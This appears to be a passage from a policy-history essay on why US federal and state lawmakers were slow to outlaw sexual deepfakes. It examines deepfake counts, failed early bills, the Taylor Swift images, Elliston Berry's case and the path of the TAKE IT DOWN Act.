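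Interest in sexual deepfakes grew from 2021 onwards, and 2023 brought new kinds of publicity. At the end of January 2023, the American streamer Brandon Ewing, known as Atrioc, accidentally showed an audience a browser tab open on a site with sexual deepfakes of other streamers. The women had large followings of their own, and some spoke publicly about the violation. By April, Hadero (2023) was reporting in *A.I. race prompts fears of deepfake porn proliferating* that experts feared easily accessible AI image tools would make the problem worse.

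In September 2023 more than twenty schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, found that boys had used an app to make fake nudes of them. In October girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that classmates had done the same. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Fortune (2023) that more and more of the abuse involved "ordinary people with ordinary targets", including high-school pupils. Undressing sites had 24 million visitors that September, according to the same article.

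Prosecutors had few laws they could use against deepfake abuse. In April 2023 a Long Island man who had posted sexual deepfakes of eleven women from the same high school, along with their names, phone numbers and addresses, received six months in jail. Rosen explains that prosecutors could secure even this sentence only because one of the images showed a minor. New York had no law at the time against sexual deepfakes of adults.

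### What the counts measured

Almost every article on the subject repeats that 96% or 98% of deepfakes are pornographic. The 96% figure comes from Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In June and July 2019 they searched the ten most visited pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and recorded 802 videos. They found another 13,254 on dedicated deepfake sites, which they located through Google and forum links. For non-pornographic videos, they counted those on YouTube channels devoted to deepfakes and searched three smaller video sites. The total was 14,678 videos, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 14,056 of them, or 96%, were pornographic.

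That percentage describes the mix of videos. If the numbers of pornographic fakes and film parodies both double, the harm doubles but the percentage stays the same. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* notes that roughly this happened between the two counts, as the total doubled while the pornographic share stayed the same. A surge in parodies would lower the percentage without reducing the harm. The result also depends on where the researchers looked. On YouTube they left out channels that had posted only an occasional deepfake, which probably inflated the pornographic share. They also could not see videos shared privately, which could have had the opposite effect.

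The number of videos can be a poor guide to the number of victims. In November 2023, MrDeepFakes held 42,986 videos, over 90% of which named the person depicted. They named 3,803 people, an average of about ten videos each, but the distribution was very uneven. Each of the ten most depicted celebrities appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40% of the people appeared in only one. A count of videos may therefore give a film star several hundred times the weight of a woman who was faked once. It also leaves out fakes that are only shared privately, such as one of a schoolgirl that her classmates send each other by phone.

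Deeptrace also reported that 99% of the people in pornographic deepfakes worked in entertainment. Its method made this result likely, because the researchers took names from the videos' titles and looked up each person's profession in Wikidata, a public database in which private individuals seldom have entries. The MrDeepFakes study checked 1,942 of the site's most frequent targets by hand, using news stories and social media, and found that 271 of them (14%) fell well short of the site's own definition of a celebrity. It found no online presence for 29. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few followers.

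Deeptrace, renamed Sensity by 2020, used a different unit in its study of the Telegram bot. Ajder and colleagues counted still images on public channels and treated the total as a rough estimate of the number of women targeted, which assumes about one image per woman. They thought the true number was much higher because nobody could count the images that users had kept private. BuzzFeed News, in *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea...*, gave a figure of more than 680,000 women for the bot's whole output. In a poll on the bot's main channel, 70% of respondents said they used it on private individuals and 16% said celebrities. Self-selected users of an abusive service are a poor sample, but the researchers found a broadly similar pattern when they examined the images themselves.

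The same company had described two very different groups of victims within about a year. Face-swapped videos required skill, a good graphics processor and many photographs, so their makers favoured actresses and singers. The bot needed only one photograph. Anyone who read only the 2019 study would have thought sexual deepfakes were a problem for the entertainment industry, while an easier tool was already spreading the abuse to people outside it.

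The 98% figure comes from a 2023 study by Home Security Heroes, a website about protection from online identity fraud. The site's analysts examined 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites, and found that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos were women (Euronews, 2023). The study also reported a 550% increase in deepfake videos since 2019, using Deeptrace's total as the baseline. FactCheckNI, which reviewed both studies, considers their methods similar. Even so, the two teams probably didn't search exactly the same places, and some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

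Another count from the same year suggests a wide margin of error. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) published an anonymous researcher's tally of 244,625 videos on 35 sites, more than two and a half times Home Security Heroes' total for all videos online. A smaller problem is that people often add the word "nonconsensual" to the 98%. Rochman (2025), in *"Unwilling Avatars" revisited*, points out that some of this material is presumably consensual, although nothing in the counts suggests that much of it is.

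All the counts show growth, which matters more for judging Congress than the exact numbers. Congressional staff could have read in September 2019 that the number of deepfake videos had doubled in seven months, and in October 2020 that a free tool had probably been used to make fake nude images of at least 100,000 women.

### What Congress proposed and what it passed

Deepfake victims had some legal options in 2018. Citron's testimony lists the claims that might fit: defamation, portrayal in a false light, intentional infliction of emotional distress and, where someone had profited, misuse of a public figure's image. Prosecutors could sometimes use the federal cyberstalking statute against someone who persistently harassed a victim, and federal law already covered sexual fakes of children. But Citron told the committee that no civil or criminal law dealt specifically with deepfakes. Most of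 the civil claims are also of little use against an anonymous poster.

Republican Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced the first federal bill on 21 December 2018, a year after Cole's article. The *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* would have made it a crime to create a deepfake for distribution, or knowingly distribute one, intending its distribution to "facilitate criminal or tortious conduct". The maximum sentence would have been two years, or ten if the fake could be expected to affect an election, a court case, foreign relations or other official business, or to facilitate violence.

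The bill never mentions sex and was poorly suited to sexual deepfakes. It defined a deepfake as a recording that a reasonable observer would falsely take to be authentic. Williams notes that sites usually label pornographic deepfakes as fake, and that most people who make them do so for sexual gratification, without meaning to deceive anyone. The maker of an openly labelled video might therefore have avoided conviction on both the definition and the intent requirement. A blackmailer would have been easier to convict, but would have faced at most two years in prison unless the scheme also involved official proceedings or violence. The U.S. Congress (2018) lists the bill under elections, fraud, subversive activities and violent crime, among other subjects, but not under sexual offences or privacy. The last action listed is the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced,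 less than two weeks before that Congress ended.

Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, took a different approach in the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which she introduced on 12 June 2019, the day before Citron testified. It would have required the makers of deepfakes to label them as altered and allowed the people depicted to sue. Omitting the label to humiliate someone with sexual content could have brought up to five years in prison. Labeling was a poor remedy for sexual deepfakes, since a maker could have met the bill's main requirement by adding a label and still distributed the deepfake. The bill died in committee, according to BillTrack50 (2019). Clarke introduced new versions in 2021 and 2023, both of which still opened with the transparency requirements.

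Congress had more success passing deepfake laws that placed no restrictions on anyone. In December 2019 the annual defence act instructed intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, to warn Congress of any aimed at American elections, and to run a prize competition for detection tools. A year later the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act directed two federal science agencies to support research on detection. The next defence act, which took effect on 1 January 2021, required the Department of Homeland Security to report on digital forgeries every year for five years. The first of these laws passed within about two years of the first press report on deepfakes, which is fast for Congress.

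Meanwhile, a separate campaign targeted the sharing of authentic intimate images. The SHIELD Act, which Representative Jackie Speier introduced in 2019 after earlier bills under other names, would have made it a federal crime to share such images without consent. The House added it to a bill renewing the Violence Against Women Act in March 2021. The version that President Biden signed a year later left out the crime and instead gave victims a right to sue in federal court. That right was an advance for people whose former partners had published their photographs, but it was of doubtful use against deepfakes. Rosen explains that because the body in a deepfake video is not the victim's, a defendant sued under such a law can argue that the video discloses nothing private about the victim. In January 2024, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act to amend the 2022 provision to include digital forgeries.

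In May 2023, almost five and a half years after Cole's article, Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. Unlike Sasse's and Clarke's bills, it dealt only with sexual deepfakes. It would have made publishing them without consent a crime and let the people depicted sue. The House did not vote on the bill that year.

### Did elections crowd out the victims?

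Many people who followed the subject blamed misplaced attention. VICE complained in 2019 that the public worried about disinformation while people were using deepfakes to harass women. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, made the same complaint to BuzzFeed News in 2020, and Williams made it in 2023.

The federal record supports them. Sasse's bill punished interference with an election five times as heavily as an ordinary offence. The hearing at which Citron described Ayyub's ordeal was titled "The National Security Challenge of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and 'Deep Fakes'". It took place three weeks after a video of the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, went viral. Somebody had slowed the recording to make her sound drunk, with ordinary editing, not AI. Representative Adam Schiff, who chaired the committee, spoke there of deepfakes' capacity "to disrupt entire campaigns".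 The intelligence reports and election warnings that Congress ordered in December 2019 dealt with the same fear.

Even people who knew the figures gave more attention to politics. Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes*, the law article that shaped much of the early debate, mentions pornographers as early adopters and argues that the harm would spread far beyond them. Ajder and colleagues gave three pages of their 2019 study to pornography and six to politics and cybersecurity. Their two main political examples were a video of Gabon's president and a sex tape said to show a Malaysian minister. People called both videos deepfakes, but experts found no sign of manipulation in either. These episodes were serious because the mere possibility of fakery had made people doubt what they saw. But the political harm was still mostly suspicion that videos were fake, while there were already thousands of examples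 of sexual harm.

Later guidance from American security agencies is weaker evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023) warns of damage to brands, impersonation of executives and access to networks, but a guide written for organisations would be expected to focus on threats to them.

Congress's attention to elections explains the subjects of the reports it ordered, but it explains less well why Congress did not ban deepfake abuse, because by the end of 2023 it had not banned election deepfakes either. If a preoccupation with elections had been the main obstacle to protecting women, Congress would probably have at least passed a law protecting candidates.

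### Speech, platforms and drafting

Rosen attributes the failure of federal bills largely to two legal obstacles, the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection from speech. David Greene of EFF warned in January 2019 that a federal crime of making malicious deepfakes could cover parody, as Axios reported in *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019).

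Such objections clearly made legislating harder, but they did not rule out a careful law. Citron told the committee that all the justices in *Alvarez* had accepted regulation of false statements that cause harm, and that the First Amendment would probably allow prosecutions for harmful impersonation. Rosen's main example, Sasse's bill, is also weaker than it looks. It attracted no co-sponsor, but Axios reported that it "flew under the radar", and Sasse introduced it the day before a government shutdown, in the last days of a Congress. Senators had hardly any time to sign it, whatever they thought about free speech.

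Section 230 protects websites from most liability for what their users post, which helps explain why victims could not simply sue the sites. This protection mattered because dedicated sites held 94% of the pornographic deepfakes that Deeptrace counted. Rosen notes that members of Congress had proposed dozens of amendments to the section over three Congresses and that none passed. But Section 230 does much less to explain why Congress did not make publishing these deepfakes a crime. It has never shielded the person who makes and uploads a fake, and it contains an exception for federal criminal law, so Congress could have created an offence without amending it.

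The First Amendment and Section 230 were still in place in May 2025, when Congress's prohibition became law. They may have slowed Congress down, but something else must have changed by then.

The early bills also had faults. Citron thought Sasse's would frighten platforms into deleting everything reported as a deepfake, including legitimate posts. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign against image-based abuse, worried instead that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that a distributor had "actual knowledge" of the fakery. By July 2019 several more bills were before Congress and state legislatures, and Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* reported that experts thought them too broad, too vague or too weak. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, said the bills were written "really quickly". Citron objected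 that a watermark would not help a woman in a sexual deepfake, because viewers react to such videos even when they know they are fake.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem arrived before the policy stream had a usable solution. This explains Congress's inaction in 2018 and 2019 well but later inaction poorly, because faulty drafting is among the easiest obstacles to remove. In the summer of 2019, Citron and Franks were already helping a House member write a better bill, and Virginia had extended its law on intimate images to altered ones, which gave Congress a model. If there had been strong pressure for a federal law, somebody would probably have produced an acceptable text well before 2023.

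### Victims with little political power

The remaining explanation is that the people who suffered could not make Congress pay attention. Of the 1,942 frequent targets on MrDeepFakes, 95% were women, only 43 were political figures, and just over a third were American. In Deeptrace's sample, 41% were American and a quarter were South Korean. On the Telegram bot, 70% of the users who answered a poll came from Russia and other former Soviet countries. A large share of the known victims therefore could not vote in American elections or ask a representative in Congress for help.

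Galperin told Fortune that many American victims never learn that the images exist, and that those who do may struggle to interest the police or pay for a lawyer. People who don't know that they have been harmed cannot organise. Victims who do find out have reason to keep quiet, because speaking publicly draws more viewers to the fake. One woman quoted by Rosen said that speaking out "opens the door for more abuse", and Citron described victims who left the internet altogether. The abuse therefore discourages the testimony that might lead to a law, whereas the earthquakes Birkland studied did not discourage engineers from campaigning afterwards.

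The film stars among the early victims had money, lawyers and press attention, but they did not use these to get a federal law before 2024. Johansson's remark suggests one reason, which is that they believed nothing would work. The Hollywood studios that employed them were the best-organised group connected to the early victims, but they lobbied against a New York bill on digital likenesses. Axios reported in July 2019 that the bill had been stuck for over a year, partly because the studios thought it too broad.

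This account fits the facts but is hard to test. Nobody measured the victims' influence independently of what Congress did, and it would be circular to infer from their loss that they were weak. The evidence does show that most of them were scattered, unaware or afraid of publicity.

The SHIELD Act, a bill to make sharing real intimate images without consent a federal crime, provides a rough check on all these explanations. These images involved no new technology, and fears about elections did not distract anyone from them. Sponsors had been revising the bill for years, and nearly every state already had a law on the subject. As with deepfakes, most of the victims were women, and many were reluctant to come forward. Congress still had not created the offence by the end of 2023, so part of the delay over deepfakes probably had nothing to do with AI. Federal legislation on online sexual abuse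 generally moved slowly, and most of what Congress did pass in these years was part of larger bills. The reports on deepfakes were in two defence acts, and the right to sue over real images was in a government spending package.

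## Did the Taylor Swift case produce the federal law?

The federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, came from the office of Senator Ted Cruz, where a Texas mother had been asking for help since before fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024. People often say that Congress did nothing about sexual deepfakes until the victim was a celebrity, and the dates seem to fit. Before the Swift images spread, Congress had gone six years without making it a crime to publish such images of adults, and President Trump signed the Act sixteen months afterward. But the bill that senators introduced within a week of the Swift images was a different one, the DEFIANCE Act, which died in the House.

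### Seventeen hours on X

The images reached X on Wednesday, 24 January 2024. Many had reportedly started on the message board 4chan and in obscure private Telegram channels, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. In a law review post, Aikey (2026) says the people who made the images probably used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator.

One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours before X suspended the account, according to figures from The Verge quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. An AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024), put the views at 47 million, while NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gave more than 27 million in 19 hours. The outlets may have checked at different times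 or looked at different posts. These totals also count views rather than individual viewers, and they leave out the copies that other accounts kept posting.

In some regions X listed "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic, which sent more people to the images. On Friday the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the images "alarming", and the White House asked Congress to legislate. X blocked searches for Swift's name over the weekend and lifted the block on Monday evening (South China Morning Post, *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches*).

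The Swift case fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than anything before it. It was sudden, it harmed a particular woman and showed others what could happen to them, and the public and the White House learned of it within two days of each other. Sexual fakes of Swift had existed since the early Reddit forums, but none had reached an audience this large. A defender of the warning-shot theory can therefore date the warning shot to January 2024 without relying on what Congress did next.

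### The bill that followed the Swift images

Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley introduced the DEFIANCE Act on 30 January, six days after the images reached X. It would have let a person depicted in a sexual "digital forgery" sue anyone who made or possessed it with intent to distribute it. The person could also have sued anyone who made, distributed or received the forgery while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the person had not consented. Victims would have had ten years to sue. Robertson (2024) pointed out in *Lawmakers propose anti-nonconsensual AI porn bill after Taylor Swift controversy* that labelling the image as fake would not have removed liability. The bill therefore avoided the main weakness of Clarke's earlier proposal.

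*The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, the sponsors' one-page summary from the Office of Senator Dick Durbin, gives the January images of Swift as its example of how people use deepfakes to harass famous women. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an advocacy group that helped write the bill, had sent Congress an open letter signed by 60 organisations in June 2023. On the day the bill was introduced, the group credited "this pressure along with the recent news regarding Taylor Swift" in *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). An advocacy group has reason to praise its own letter and to put a star's name in a press release, so the statement is only modest evidence about either cause.

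Six days is very little time to write a bill with victims' groups, which suggests that some of the work came before the Swift images. The drafters could also build on the 2022 law, which already let people sue over authentic images. A Senate hearing may also explain the date. The day after the bill appeared, the Judiciary Committee, which Durbin chaired, questioned the chief executives of technology companies about child safety online, TIME reported. The committee is unlikely to have arranged that hearing in under a week, and preparing for it gave Durbin a separate reason to introduce a bill on online abuse.

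Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had been a target of sexual deepfakes, introduced the House version on 7 March. On 12 June Durbin asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), he described an Illinois high school where at least 22 students had learned in March that they appeared in deepfakes. He mentioned singers among the prominent victims but did not name Swift. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming objected that the bill would expose platforms to lawsuits, and recommended "the Cruz-Klobuchar bill" instead. Durbin answered that his bill put no liability on platforms.

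The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously the following month. None of the four original sponsors mentioned Swift in their statements in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill*. The House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 21 May 2025, two days after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law.

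### The bill that became law

On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned from a friend that a classmate had used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of nine girls, including Berry and her friends, into fake nudes. He was sending the images to other students from Snapchat accounts. On 20 October Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that she was among the girls targeted at Westfield High School in New Jersey.

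Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, reported the accounts to Snapchat, but the company did not respond to her or to a warrant from the sheriff's department. In December 2023 McAdams began contacting state representatives and Senator Cruz, a Texas Republican. Cruz's office responded in April 2024, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025), and later flew her to Washington to discuss a possible bill.

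McAdams and Berry met Cruz himself in June. When he heard that the images were still up after eight and a half months, he told his staff to call Snapchat, and by his account the company removed them within an hour. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 18 June with twelve other senators. The bill made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Lummis had referred to the bill on the Senate floor on 12 June, so a draft was probably well advanced when Cruz met the family. If Berry's case prompted the bill, it probably did so through Cruz's staff in the spring.

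On 26 June Cruz held a hearing in Dallas, where Berry, Mani and McAdams testified. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025), records McAdams saying that if the family had been Taylor Swift, the images "would have come down immediately". Cruz made the same comparison. The influencer Caryn Marjorie had already raised the same grievance in Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes*, after her fans alerted her to sexual deepfakes of her and the account posting them stayed online despite her reports. X had in fact taken 17 hours to deal with the main Swift post, and copies remained, but the contrast helped Cruz argue that ordinary people needed a right to removal.

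Senator Cory Booker at first blocked the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but endorsed it after a round of amendments in November. Gandhi and Billen (2025) describe the amendments in *The US Senate's Passage of the TAKE IT DOWN ACT is Progress*. Both worked for Encode, an AI advocacy group that supported the two bills. The amendments lowered the penalties for fakes, required prosecutors to prove a lack of consent, and replaced the word "deepfake" with "digital forgery" to match the definition in the DEFIANCE Act. The final law therefore included some of the DEFIANCE Act, the bill that followed the Swift images.

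The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 3 December 2024. Two weeks later congressional leaders put it in a 1,547-page spending bill, and Cruz's office announced that it was on track to become law that week. Then Elon Musk and Trump urged lawmakers to reject the spending deal. Speaker Mike Johnson withdrew it, as Axios (2024) reported, and the replacement left out the deepfake provisions. Musk's company X had lobbied for the act, according to The Independent.

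Cruz reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 13 February. On 3 March Melania Trump, the First Lady, joined Berry, Mani and House leaders at a roundtable in the Capitol, where the Speaker and the majority leader promised to bring the bill to a vote. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, with Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison opposing it because they feared censorship. The president signed it on 19 May.

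### How long Congress took

The lag depends on the event from which one counts.

| Starting point | Date | Months to signature |
|---|---|---|
| First in-depth press report on deepfakes | 11 December 2017 | 89 |
| First federal deepfake bill (Sasse) | 21 December 2018 | 77 |
| Morelle's bill on sexual deepfakes | May 2023 | 24 |
| Berry learns of the images | 2 October 2023 | 20 |
| Swift images reach X | 24 January 2024 | 16 |
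| TAKE IT DOWN Act introduced | 18 June 2024 | 11 |

About 73 of the 89 months had passed before the Swift images reached X. Congress then acted fairly quickly, although the spending dispute, which had little to do with deepfakes, delayed the bill by five months. If the December deal had held, the lag from the Swift case would have been about eleven months. Lawmaking therefore sped up around the start of 2024, but the reason can't be determined from the timing, because the school cases came within four months of the Swift case and nearly every explanation puts the change at about the same time.

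### Which steps does each explanation account for?

Process tracing can distinguish between the explanations where they predict different steps. The Swift case best explains the timing of the DEFIANCE Act. By January 2024, Morelle's bill had nearly two dozen co-sponsors from both parties, according to ITIF's *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent the Fake Explicit Images*, but Congress had not acted on it in eight months. Then four senators, including the chair and the senior Republican of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the DEFIANCE Act in the same week as the Swift scandal and cited the scandal. The committee's hearing may explain some of that timing, but it doesn't explain why the senators mentioned Swift or why the White House called for legislation.

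The Swift case explains much less about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. McAdams began contacting Cruz's office at least three weeks before the images reached X. The law's removal rule also suits Berry's problem better than Swift's. X took about 17 hours to suspend the account behind the most-viewed Swift post, so a 48-hour deadline would not have made it act sooner. The same deadline would have spared Berry more than eight months of waiting. Congress could have addressed the Swift case with a much shorter deadline or with duties for the companies whose image generators made the fakes, but it included neither.

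*Cheap image generators* explain why cases appeared in so many schools at once. Berry and Mani lived nearly 2,000 miles apart and became victims in the same month. At the Dallas hearing, Cruz listed incidents in New Jersey, Illinois, Washington, California, Florida and Texas, and Durbin had a case in his home state of Illinois. Senators who might have treated deepfakes as Hollywood's problem now had victims among their constituents. If Aikey is right about Microsoft Designer, cheap generators also produced the Swift images. The scandal and the demand for a law would then partly share a cause, and some of the Swift case's apparent effect would be due to the technology. But generators cannot explain why one bill passed and the other did not.

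The families' campaign explains why Cruz took up the subject and why his bill concentrated on removal. Cruz told The Texas Tribune that "Elliston was the impetus for this bill", and Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that Berry and her mother had inspired it. A politician gains more from helping a constituent than from helping a billionaire singer, so his account deserves a little skepticism, as does the DEFIANCE sponsors' use of Swift. But the dates and the contents of the bill support him. The four months that McAdams waited for an answer weaken this explanation, because Cruz's office responded after the Swift scandal, the introduction of the DEFIANCE Act and the Illinois case, any of which could have made her message seem more important.

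Earlier advocacy explains why usable drafts existed. By January 2024, 48 states had criminalised sharing authentic intimate images without consent, and these laws had survived repeated First Amendment challenges. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned on the subject for years, joined Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in a letter urging Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act before the end of 2024. This work gave legislators the solution that Kingdon's policy stream had lacked in 2018. It does not explain the timing, since advocates had been asking Congress for a federal crime since at least 2016. The law that finally passed covers authentic images as well as fakes, which suggests the AI cases moved Congress to act on an older problem when advocacy alone had not.

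Melania Trump's support explains only the last step. The Senate had passed the bill twice before the March roundtable. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) cites a Cruz spokesperson, who said that the hardest part was securing floor time in the House and that "it happened quickly because of her". This is plausible, but House leaders had accepted the bill as part of the December spending deal before she campaigned for it. She probably made the vote come sooner, and may have kept the bill from being lost in another dispute.

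*The wider attention to AI after ChatGPT* made people more receptive to a deepfake law. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, presented the DEFIANCE Act as an example of the guardrails he wanted for AI, according to techyes' *Senate passes defiance act non consensual intimate ai deepfakes*. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 84% of Americans favoured making nonconsensual deepfake pornography illegal. But if concern about AI had been the main cause, Congress would probably have passed other restrictions on AI too, and Chow called the TAKE IT DOWN Act the first major law on harm from AI. Its sponsors mostly argued that it would protect teenagers and discipline social media companies, so a separate movement in Congress for children's online safety probably helped it more than concern about AI did.

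Two further causes help explain why this bill succeeded where the DEFIANCE Act failed. Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, which gave him more control over the agenda. His staff also worked hard to keep technology companies from opposing the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that companies accepted it largely because it relied on the Federal Trade Commission for enforcement and did not change Section 230. Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap all endorsed it. The number of supporting organisations rose from more than 40 at the Dallas hearing to nearly 90 in December and over 100 by February. Most of this support arrived long after the Swift scandal was out of the news, and organised lobbying explains it better than public alarm does.

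### Was the celebrity case decisive?

The strongest argument that the Swift case produced the law is that earlier bills had failed. Before 2024, bills by Sasse, Clarke and Morelle never reached a vote, although newspapers had reported on abused schoolgirls and DeepNude, and 60 organisations had written to Congress. Within six months of the Swift images, the Senate had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which then helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Klobuchar sponsored both bills. Lummis, who co-sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, presented it as the better alternative to the DEFIANCE Act, and later amendments borrowed the DEFIANCE Act's definition. According to Axios (2025), the Sexual Violence Prevention Association helped write the DEFIANCE Act and pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. On this view, McAdams's complaint would have gone unanswered, like those of many other parents, if Swift had not made deepfakes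 a subject that every senator's staff recognised. The DEFIANCE Act's failure in the House would matter little, because the bill had kept attention on deepfakes and that attention helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The best case that the Swift episode only hastened the law starts in 2023, when Morelle had a bill specifically on sexual deepfakes, advocates were recruiting supporters, and cheap tools were producing victims in one school district after another. These cases continued in the spring of 2024 independently of the Swift scandal, and a senator with a teenage victim among his constituents would eventually have acted. Cruz, who has two teenage daughters, had such a constituent before the scandal began. He also had influence over House Republicans that the Democrats leading the DEFIANCE Act lacked. The bill most closely tied to Swift failed, whereas the one that passed addressed a schoolgirl's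 problem and advanced through endorsements, a committee chairmanship and the First Lady's support.

The second case is stronger for the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it explains more of the steps between June 2024 and May 2025. The first is stronger for the DEFIANCE Act. Swift may still have had an important effect on Cruz's staff, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the delay until April fits rather poorly. If the scandal had made McAdams's message urgent, the staff would probably have answered in February, when deepfakes were still in the news. The Illinois case in March or an ordinary backlog of constituent mail would explain the timing at least as well.

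Congress passed no law against publishing sexual deepfakes of adults until after the Taylor Swift scandal, and the scandal probably sped up legislation. But it was not enough on its own, and Congress might well have acted without it. Congress seems to have waited until schoolgirls' families had the support of a powerful senator who could find terms that the platforms would accept.

Berry's case in Aledo was also a visible harm caused by AI, and it led to a law, which supports the weak version of the warning-shot theory. But it did not shock the whole country at once, as a focusing event should. It reached Congress because her mother, McAdams, kept asking for help. The most useful missing evidence is Cruz's office correspondence between December 2023 and April 2024. If his staff decided to answer McAdams because of the Swift images, the celebrity case contributed much more to the federal law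 than the public record can establish.

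## Did governments act without a celebrity case?

In March 2019, after someone tagged a state legislator in a Facebook post, Virginia made it a crime to spread some sexual deepfakes. This was almost five years before the fake images of Taylor Swift reached X. By the time of the Swift scandal, at least nine other US states, South Korea and the United Kingdom also had laws on sexual deepfakes, and China had rules covering deepfakes in general. Governments could therefore pass laws without a celebrity scandal. But about 40 US states had done nothing in the six years before the scandal, and nearly all of them acted in the two years after it.

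### Virginia, California and Florida

Marcus Simon, the Virginia delegate who sponsored the bill, described its origins in a local newspaper column, *Marcus Simon's Richmond Report* (2019). A few weeks before the 2019 session, he saw a Facebook post linking to a newspaper article about harassers who put women's faces into pornographic videos and sent the videos to employers and relatives. Simon had introduced legislation in 2014 on revenge pornography, meaning authentic sexual images shared without consent, and the state's lawyers helped him draft an update. A subcommittee worked on the wording so that it would not cover cartoons or parody. The law took effect on 1 July 2019.

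The Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) made a small change. It extended an existing offence to protect a recognisable person whose image someone had used to create or alter a picture. A prosecutor must still prove that the defendant spread the image maliciously and intended to coerce, harass or intimidate, and internet services are still not responsible for what their users post. The offence is a misdemeanour.

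California's governor signed a different kind of law on 3 October 2019. The California Legislature's *Depiction of individual using digital or electronic technology* (2019) created no crime, but it lets people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly shares them without consent. Those who win can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Labelling the video as fake is no defence, but the law exempts newsworthy material and matters of legitimate public concern. Victims gain little by suing someone who has no money.

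Famous people had a part in the California law, though no single scandal prompted it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, as CEB's *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season, California Legislates Deepfakes* (2019) reported, and the union said that many of the victims were its members. Film stars who had seen no point in suing individually got a law through their union. SAG-AFTRA also backed New York's bill, which its *Legislation Establishes Protections Against Revenge Porn and "Deep Fakes"* called "hard-fought". The governor signed the bill on 30 November 2020, according to LegiScan's *NY A05605* (2020). The law gave victims a right to sue, and New York added a criminal offence in 2023.

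Lauren Book, the Democratic leader in Florida's state senate, sponsored a deepfake bill after she became the target of what the Florida Senate Minority Office's *Senate Passes Leader Book Bill to Combat Cyber Trafficking, Deepfakes* (2022) called "an exploitive digital sex crime". Sabrina Javellana, a city commissioner depicted in deepfakes, testified for the bill in committee. The senate approved it unanimously, and it took effect on 1 October 2022, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1798* (2022). Book was well known in Florida politics but hardly a national celebrity, though unlike Elliston Berry's mother, she had a seat in the legislature.

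### Counting the states

The yearly counts in the table below come from two trackers. The figures up to 2023 are based on a list by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. Its *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* lists nine states that had acted by December 2023, but it leaves out Florida and dates New York's first law to 2023 instead of 2020. The table corrects both points. The later figures come from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) gives the total for January 2025, and its *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* gives the total for 9 January 2026.

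| End of year | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 |
| 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 32 | 22 |
| 2025 | 46 | 14 |

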